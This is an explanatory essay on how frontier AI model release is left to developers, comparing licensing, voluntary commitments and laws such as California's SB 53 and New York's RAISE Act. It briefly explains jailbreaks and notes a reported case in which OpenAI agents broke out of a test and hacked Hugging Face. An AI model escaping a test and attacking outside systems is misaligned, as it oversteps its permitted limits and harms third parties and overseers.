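# Leaving AI model release to developers: the laissez-faire approach, the reliance on companies' own testing and fixes, and the strain on it

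## What does it mean to leave model release to developers?

In most countries a company may release a powerful AI model it has built without asking anyone's permission. The company tests the model, fixes what it thinks needs fixing and decides when it is safe enough. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models before release, but by agreement with the developer. Writers on AI policy often call this laissez-faire, a French phrase for leaving people to act as they choose.

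China is the largest exception. Companies there generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before opening a chatbot to the public. Few other governments have the means to control whether a finished model reaches users. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for a group of measures that includes control over deployment.

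### The model, the tests and the decision

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The World Internet Conference's definition sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so the frontier moves as the technology does. Lawmakers, however, need a threshold that companies can check in advance, and many have used the amount of computation that goes into training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as the emerging standard but admitted that it is only a proxy. Regulating by what a model can do would be more direct, but developers often learn that only after training the model, or even after releasing it.

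Release means making the model available outside the company, to everyone or to chosen customers. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Or it can publish the trained parameters, known as weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model, which is then called open-weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, counts the choice among these options as a safety measure, since a developer can start with a small group of users and widen access later. The American developer Anthropic started this way in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to around 50 large firms. Use inside the company that built the model is called internal deployment, and a rule about release does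 not cover it.

Before releasing a model, developers test its dangerous abilities (could it help a novice make a biological weapon?), its behaviour (does it deceive its users or go beyond its instructions?) and its safeguards, the measures that stop people from misusing it. If the tests turn up a risk, the developer can try to fix it, which is called remediation.

If testers find that a new model can write working attack code, the developer might train the model to refuse such requests or filter its answers. These safeguards can leave the ability itself in place, so testers also attempt jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to do what the safeguards are meant to prevent, for example by disguising a forbidden request as something harmless. The developer may also limit access to customers it has vetted, or hold the model back altogether. Finally, someone in the company has to judge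 whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, an April 2026 analysis of AI governance, found no forum to which developers must justify that judgement.

### From no rules to licensing

A government that wants more say than this has several options. They run roughly in order of strictness:

| Regime | What the developer must do before release | Who decides on release |
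|---|---|---|
| No special rules | Obey general law | The developer |
| Voluntary promises | Whatever it has promised, for as long as it stands by the promise | The developer |
| Published rules | Publish its own safety rules and follow them | The developer, within rules it wrote itself |
| Compulsory outside testing | Let an independent body test the model | The developer, with the outside results in hand |
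| Licensing | Satisfy an authority that the model is safe enough | The authority |

Only licensing takes the release decision away from the developer. The other regimes change what the developer has to find out, write down or show to others. Belfield sketches a path along which companies first share their own test results with the government, then independent bodies run their own tests, and eventually a regulator authorises each high-risk release and can demand more tests, safeguards or training. The last step is much bigger than the others because it lets a regulator refuse a release, whereas outside testers can only report the dangers they find.

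Laissez-faire covers the first two regimes. The promises companies make can be quite detailed. According to Bengio and colleagues, 16 developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, which are their own written rules on which abilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. But nobody can force a company to make such a promise or to keep it. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 study of ways to govern AI models in use, treats this lack of legal authority as the defining feature of self-regulation. An industry body can bind its members, but not a company that stays out or someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it.

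The third regime is a borderline case. If a law requires developers to publish their rules and follow them, a developer that breaks its own rules also breaks the law. But the law need not specify what the rules contain, so a company with lax rules could comply by following them. California's SB 53 is roughly this type of law, and it requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the statute covers reporting and gives no one authority over deployment.

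Outside testing, the fourth regime, would require access that few outsiders now have. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, calls for third parties to verify developers' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Most outside assessments at that time relied on what companies had made public. When assessors saw more, the developer could substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and whether the results were published.

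General law applies under every one of these regimes. A developer whose carelessness causes harm may owe damages for negligence. One that lies to customers or investors about its tests may commit fraud, and a person who uses a model to break into a bank's network commits a computer crime whatever the model's maker did. These laws mostly work after the event. They can make a developer more cautious, but the developer still decides how cautious to be. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for licensing frontier models, makes this point in a footnote, treating negligence liability as one more cost in a firm's own calculation of risk.

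### Drugs, cars and software

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep infections. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic ingredient of antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* uses the case to argue that AI regulation is about where drug regulation was just before the disaster, because companies choose their own tests and may choose the wrong ones.

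Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to object. After a second drug disaster, mostly abroad, Congress amended the law in 1962 to give the agency 180 days and introduce clinical trials of both safety and effectiveness. An American company now cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

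The US government writes safety standards for cars, covering features such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. No official approves a new design before it goes on sale. Once cars are on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can buy and test them, and it can order a recall if a car fails a standard or has a dangerous defect.

Ordinary software has neither safeguard. A publisher in the United States can put a word processor or a game on sale the day it is finished. There is no general federal safety standard for it to meet, and no agency with a general power to recall it. (Software in aircraft or medical devices is a different matter, because those products have regulators of their own.)

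In American law, AI models most resemble ordinary software. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the order that President Trump signed in June, highlights a clause saying that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials in his administration had talked in early 2026 of an "FDA for AI", as Tech Policy Press recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The European Union is closer to the car system. Its AI Act requires no approval before release, but it allows the European Commission to order a model off the market.

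AI models still differ from cars in two ways, even in Europe. First, carmakers certify their vehicles against government-written tests with numerical requirements. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Licensing faces the same problem, because a government would have to write the tests before it could license models. *Certified Safe* favours licensing, but it lists among the main obstacles writing specific requirements for a safe release and designing reliable experiments to check each one.

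The other difference concerns recalls. A model that runs on the developer's own computers is easier to recall than any car, because the developer can cut off every user at once. An open-weight model is impossible to recall, because once the developer has published the weights, the model is "beyond anyone's power to withdraw", according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. A recall power like the one for cars would therefore work well for models that developers host themselves but do almost nothing for open-weight models.

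The heads of the leading companies disagree about which comparison fits. Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants frontier models to be tested and audited "like airplanes", with releases blocked or reversed if the models fail. Sam Altman of OpenAI once argued for strict government oversight but now opposes approval before launch, saying it would hold back innovation and competitiveness.

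### Laissez-faire and the light touch

Some opponents of licensing also reject laissez-faire, meaning no rules, in favor of a "light touch", meaning some rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) starts from Anthropic's warning that Mythos was too dangerous to release generally, and notes that large companies and the US government appeared to believe it. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes light-touch regulation as dealing with core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

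Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, gives one of the fuller accounts of which rules are needed. Stout argues that the danger in most worrying scenarios comes from particular capabilities and who can get at them, and seldom from a model's mere existence. The law should therefore forbid specific kinds of misuse clearly and enforceably. It might also have companies watch for suspicious patterns of use, or check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive functions, much as banks do. Within those limits, firms would be free to act. Stout opposes general oversight of whole systems, partly because it could slow the spread of AI tools that defenders need, but concedes that the case for the alternative is not obvious.

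The proposal leaves a gap for open-weight models, because identity checks need someone who controls access. It also depends on the developer knowing which of a model's capabilities are sensitive, and therefore on how good the developer's tests are. Under Stout's light touch, as under laissez-faire, the developer decides whether to release a model. Other people use "light touch" to mean a duty to publish safety rules, so one can't tell much about a proposal from the phrase alone. Critics are dismissive of both labels. The Irish Times (2026) called self-regulation of AI "a dangerous myth" in the headline of an April editorial.

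The Economist, which has long supported free markets, had reached a similar view three days before that editorial. Its leading article of 16 April, *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026), called a laissez-faire approach "no longer politically tenable or strategically wise".

The political claim rests on public opinion. Seven in ten Americans expected AI to hurt job opportunities, opposition to data centres was growing, and politicians had begun to see AI as a big issue for the 2028 elections. The strategic claim rests mainly on Mythos, which in the wrong hands could threaten banks, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The Economist also thought that excessive regulation would hand the AI race to China, and that open-source developers were only months behind the leaders in any case. It floated a scheme in which trusted users get new models first and industry-led bodies certify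 them before wider sale, but listed "grave problems" with it, including weaker competition and a two-tier economy.

Neither claim is about how well developers had done the job. In the case that prompted the article, the developer had found the danger itself and held the model back, which The Economist called wise. The magazine argued that a country should not have to count on the next company doing the same. In early July, its article *America should not imprison frontier AI* said that the United States had "started licensing AI releases" through improvised government pressure, without a licensing law, and called the results so far a mess. The April judgement can still be tested on how reliable developers' promises, tests and fixes have proved to be, and on whether anything else would work better.

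## Why did governments choose this approach?

The United States had left software companies alone for decades before anyone built a frontier model. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework for internet commerce. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, credits the policy of that period with making freedom to innovate the American default (*Testimony, Hearing on "White House Overreach on AI"*, 2024). He champions "permissionless innovation", the idea that society does best when inventors need no prior approval (R Street Institute, *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*).

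Thierer's main evidence is that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American, while it is hard to name one from Europe, which regulated more heavily. This is suggestive, but the United States also has deeper capital markets and a more unified home market, so light regulation can't explain the whole gap. Thierer and others have since made more specific arguments for leaving AI models to their developers, each of which depends on different facts.

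### What developers know

A company that has built a model knows far more about it than any official, and it stands to lose customers and reputation if the model causes serious damage. Lyons (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another free-market think tank, argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that developers therefore have good reason to police themselves when the stakes are high. Lyons's example is Anthropic's Mythos model. The company's own tests revealed the danger, and it gave defenders a head start without any government requiring it to.

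Officials would struggle to match that knowledge. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had a budget of $15 million in July 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year.

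Lyons adds that models are harder to certify than drugs, because a drug has fixed chemistry and measurable risks, while a model can receive an almost endless range of requests. Even developers with full access to their models cannot eliminate hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), so Lyons doubts that a government could certify a model as safe. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list similar reasons why drug-style approval might suit frontier AI badly, among them that the product is hard to define and its harms are deeply uncertain. But they think better testing methods could overcome some of these problems.

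Lyons's point about uncertainty also counts against relying on companies. If developers cannot predict how their models will fail, a company's judgement that its model is safe is also partly a guess. Lyons could reply that the company bears the consequences of a bad guess and the official does not, but that is an argument about incentives rather than knowledge. The shortage of expertise is partly due to a shortage of money, which Congress could supply, and a government can order companies to hand over their test results. The argument therefore depends on how much developers' tests find and whether officials would judge the same results any worse.

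### Rules that go out of date

Developers change their models faster than legislatures change laws. Thierer and Neil Chilson made this point in 2023, in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. Companies were updating AI systems weekly or even daily, so many compulsory audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them. A sequel, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the figure for drugs runs from discovery to registration and the regulator's review is only part of that.)

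In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by large AI models. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, in which case the public would have a "false sense of security".

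Lawmakers can avoid some of this by letting an agency revise the details. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations until the Commerce Secretary set new criteria, which the secretary then had to update regularly. The order's description of the danger also still applies. Its examples of worrying abilities included "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", two and a half years before Mythos.

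The argument is therefore strongest against detailed tests and numerical thresholds written into a statute. It is much weaker against a duty to have a safety policy and follow it, because developers can revise their policies as their models change. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the governor that the bill's required "safeguards and policies" mostly amounted to this duty. It is uncertain how well an agency could keep detailed tests and thresholds up to date, since federal rulemaking often takes a year or more.

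### Delay and China

People can also die when a useful product is delayed. The main example in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* is beta blockers, a family of heart drugs. The FDA first approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites expert estimates that delays to these and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It attributes the delays to the agency's incentives, because the public blames officials when an approved drug does harm but seldom notices the people who die waiting for one. Delaying a general-purpose AI model could hold back medical diagnosis, drug discovery and cyber defence at once.

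Delay also threatens America's lead over China. Thierer told Congress that it would have been a "Sputnik moment" if a Chinese company had launched a major generative model first. President Trump made the same case in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order describes a race with adversaries "for supremacy" that American companies can win only if they are free of "cumbersome regulation".

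The beta-blocker delays lasted years. A few weeks' review of an AI model would do far less harm, especially if users already had the previous model. The people at risk are also different. A bad drug mostly harms those who take it, whereas a model that criminals use to attack a hospital harms patients who never used it or agreed to the risk.

China's own security assessments complicate the argument about China, because Chinese companies have remained serious competitors in spite of them. This suggests that a country can require some form of approval and still compete. It is only weak evidence that approval causes little delay, because the Chinese assessment is largely about political content, and testing for dangerous abilities might take much longer. If the American lead is only a few months, a long review could use up most of it, but a short one would not.

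### Incumbents and political pressure

Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance teams that start-ups often can't. Lyons notes that economists were less surprised than most when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023, since established companies have often found regulation a convenient way to limit competition. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Thierer and Chilson warn of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees.

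Politicians might also misuse a licensing agency. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, expects that officials with the power to approve models would use it to punish companies they disliked. The risk is greater with AI than with most products because models produce speech. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* suggests that compulsory approval might even be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs.

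Lawmakers can protect most start-ups by regulating only the largest models, which few small companies can afford to train. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it did this. Any threshold high enough to spare small companies will also miss small models that turn out to be dangerous. The strength of the objection that regulation favors incumbents depends mostly on where the threshold sits and how much compliance costs companies just above it.

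The fear of political pressure also assumes that a government has little leverage without a licensing law, which proved wrong in June 2026.

### Lawsuits, and harms that had not happened

If a model causes harm, the victims can sue. Lyons expects lawsuits to show, case by case, which abilities and design choices cause real injuries, and he expects industry standards to develop from the results. He admits this is slower and messier than licensing. Thierer adds that existing agencies can already recall products and punish deceptive practices, and that the common law can deal with risks nobody foresaw.

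For this to work, victims need to trace the harm to a developer that can pay. That is plausible when a company's own chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, but much less so when unknown criminals use a downloaded model to shut down a hospital. The damage from a large attack could also exceed what any company is worth.

The Trump administration has also proposed limiting developers' liability in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, to stop states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". States could still enforce general laws against fraud and protect consumers. But the proposal would remove some of a developer's liability for criminal misuse by others, which is the harm that people fear most from a model like Mythos. Anyone who wants courts to replace regulators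 therefore has reason to oppose that clause.

Thierer also argued in 2024 that most of the feared harms had not occurred. He wrote that too much of the debate came from the "dystopian plots of science fiction stories", and that the law should judge what AI systems do in practice. Newsom took a milder position. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, but he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

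This argument was bound to weaken as models improved. A clean record in 2024 showed that the models of 2024 were tolerably safe in the hands of the people using them, but it was little evidence that later models with new abilities would be safe too. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Having this ability is not the same as causing harm, but nobody could dismiss it as science fiction any more.

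### From promises to a veto

The first major American decision came in July 2023, when President Biden invited seven companies to the White House to announce a set of promises. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to:

- test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts
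- share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks
- publish their systems' abilities, limits and appropriate uses
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

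These promises gave the government no say over release, and the fact sheet set no penalty for breaking them. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the promises about particular systems covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best. Those promises therefore excluded models already on sale. The White House presented the deal as a first step and said it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation.

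Biden issued the order in October. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the 1950s, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government on their training plans, security and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and a model's ability to copy itself. The order counted a model as potentially dangerous even if safeguards stopped users from using its dangerous ability.

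A company that had sent in its results under the reporting rule needed no permission to release its model, so Thierer overstated the rule's effect when he accused Biden of treating AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". His legal complaint was better founded. He argued that Biden had used a law meant to encourage production to restrict it, and that the next president could undo the order "with the stroke of a pen".

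SB 1047 would have gone further than the federal order. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to California's attorney general and be able to shut down the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Besides the problem of small models, Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

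Newsom thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing, so he was not defending laissez-faire in principle. He argued for waiting partly on the grounds that federal experts, including those at the US AI Safety Institute (which later became CAISI), were already working on the risks. Less than four months after the veto, a new president began to dismantle the federal policy around the institute.

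### The race as federal policy

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). According to Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), Trump considered the duty to share test results one of Biden's most "radical practices". Three days later, Trump signed a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which attributes America's position in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit.

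Repealing Biden's rule had a practical drawback, because the rule had covered jailbreaks. In June 2026, a dispute over a jailbreak led the government to restrict an Anthropic model. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared way to rate jailbreaks might have avoided the restrictions.

In July 2025 the White House published its main AI strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan*, which set out to create conditions for "private-sector-led innovation". *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an instruction to the White House budget office to lead a search for regulations to revise or repeal. The plan's introduction calls the AI race "America's to win", but also asks the government to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks".

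By December 2025, the states were the main source of new AI rules. That month Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Secretary to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump argued that 50 different sets of rules were especially hard on start-ups, and promised a "minimally burdensome national standard" in their place.

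Only Congress could pass such a standard, and the White House set out what it wanted in the legislative framework of March 2026. States would lose the power to regulate AI development, and Congress would create no new federal body to write rules for AI. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields, helped by industry-led standards. National security agencies would need enough technical skill to understand frontier models and would consult the developers, but the framework gave them no power to stop a release.

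Biden treated companies' promises as a stopgap, while Trump saw the absence of rules as an advantage in itself. Congress passed no comprehensive AI safety law under either president, despite years of attempts by members of both parties. The federal government's laissez-faire approach was therefore partly a choice and partly the result of failed legislation.

### Britain builds a testing institute

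The British government also decided against a new law at first, but it put more emphasis on learning about the models. In a March 2023 white paper, it left AI to existing regulators. That October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said Britain would not rush to regulate, and questioned how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His government set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models with the developers' agreement.

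Sunak reasoned from the same ignorance that Lyons describes, but he hired people to do some of the testing that Lyons concludes officials should leave to companies. But an institute without legal powers sees only what developers choose to show it. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill for them by the end of 2025.

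### What defenders say after Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model changed few minds about licensing among defenders of the laissez-faire approach. James Pethokoukis, an economics writer at AEI, accepts in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026) that the model altered the political debate, but argues that it does not "change the right answer". He thinks it doesn't matter for policy whether Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities. Lyons, writing on the same day in May, accepted that models like Mythos pose "very clear risks" but argued that Anthropic's response showed self-policing at work.

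Defenders of the laissez-faire approach now accept a larger government role than they wanted in 2023. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* supports voluntary testing, shared standards, quick responses to specific threats and early access to new models for cyber defenders. It appeared after Kevin Hassett, a senior White House adviser, suggested releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe".

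The order that Trump signed on 2 June made government review voluntary, which seemed to settle the matter in the defenders' favour. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by CSIS, a Washington security think tank, called the approach laissez-faire. But ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions that led Anthropic to shut off Mythos and its public version, Fable, until the end of the month.

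Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* identifies Ball as the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan. Ball concluded that voluntary review was really compulsory licensing. He complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Rinehart objected in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) that officials were devising the standards in secret.

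Londoño still considers FDA-style approval a bad way to govern AI, but he thinks the informal version may be worse. The FDA must base its decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and a system created by Congress would require officials to publish their reasons and hear appeals. He therefore wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what the executive branch can do.

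The case for laissez-faire has changed. Its defenders once asked Congress mainly to keep regulators away from developers, but some now want a statute to restrain a government that is already involved. A supporter of licensing could accept most of Londoño's complaints and answer them with public criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. That would still leave the arguments about delay, incumbents and the limits of official knowledge. Thierer was still making the broader case in August. R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* summarises a discussion he joined that month on whether existing law and liability could deal with AI's harms without government control over release.

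## What must a developer do by law before a release?

The main laws written for frontier models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Each requires the largest developers to have a written safety policy, assess their models for extreme risks and report the results, but none requires developers to ask permission before a release. The New York law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

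| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, with annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
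| By the day of release | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | The same, and file a disclosure statement | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and document the work |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice) |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
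| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

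A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer applies, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must follow the framework and review it at least once a year.

A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet this requirement with a system card, the report that most leading developers already publish with a model. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a developer can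 publish both at the same time, and officials get no waiting period in which to object.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user
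- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

Under that wording, a gang that closely directs a model through a hospital's network seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. SB 53 probably lets developers decide whether to test for such misuse.

After release, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophic risk has come about. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts even without such harm, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. *California's first AI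 safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the threshold was not met when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Large developers must also send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. This duty is one of the few that can apply to a model long before its release.

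Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. Smaller frontier developers are also legally required to publish their reports and disclose incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to comply.

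### How much the developer still decides

SB 53 mostly makes self-regulation compulsory, most clearly in its provisions on thresholds. The framework must define them, but the developer decides how strict they are. Suppose two companies test whether their models help novices make a biological weapon. One decides that any measurable help is too much, while the other tolerates help that saves a novice a few weeks. Both can comply if they publish their thresholds and act on them.

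The developer also chooses its own tests and safeguards. It must disclose how far outsiders took part in the assessments, but it need not involve any. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier models, notes that in July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote.

A developer can also change the rules in its own framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could apparently relax a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that would have failed the old threshold, and publish the new framework almost a month later. Nobody could stop the release, though an attentive reader might notice the change, because the report due on Tuesday would have to summarise the assessment under the framework.

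The framework must describe how the developer reviews its test results when deciding whether to release a model, but the statute does not limit what the developer may decide. A company whose tests found a catastrophic risk could publish a summary of the finding and release the model anyway, if its framework allowed that. It would risk a negligence suit but could not be fined under SB 53. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, writes that nothing in the state's law "sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release".

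Some provisions go beyond self-regulation. Whatever its framework contains, a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. Developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. The state, not the company, defines which incidents developers must report. These provisions concern honesty and disclosure, and none sets a minimum level of safety for a model.

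Even so, the law makes formerly voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer in California must have a framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer ignores it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point. In November 2026, California's government published recommendations that go further, under which "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

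### Who checks that developers comply

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the bill's sponsors dropped them to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

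*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, takes a more favourable view of the law's design. Regulating AI too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because companies know the technology best, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims.

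The study calls SB 53 a "critical first step", and its main conclusion is that California's early choices in carrying out the law will affect how the state manages AI risks for years. It highlights the choices of which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Detail matters a great deal because nobody can show that a company has broken a vague framework. The study also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

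The "trust but verify" approach is much less developed on verification than on trust. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but the statute gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, which could help the attorney general in a lawsuit, but there would first need to be a reason to sue. The public will see little of the incident reports, because the law exempts them from disclosure and the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027. The study's list of unfinished work includes much of this.

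California passed two laws on auditing in 2026, and neither makes a developer hire an auditor. Moses explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-credentialed auditors, and that the criteria for choosing them are due in May 2027. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court can take such an audit into account, but the audit does not settle the case. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029.

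### New York and Illinois

New York came close to limiting which models developers could release. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it at the time. Under that version, a developer could have broken the law by releasing a dangerous model even if it had followed its own policy.

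Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill put broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity". She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the compromise replaced much of the text with language like California's but kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

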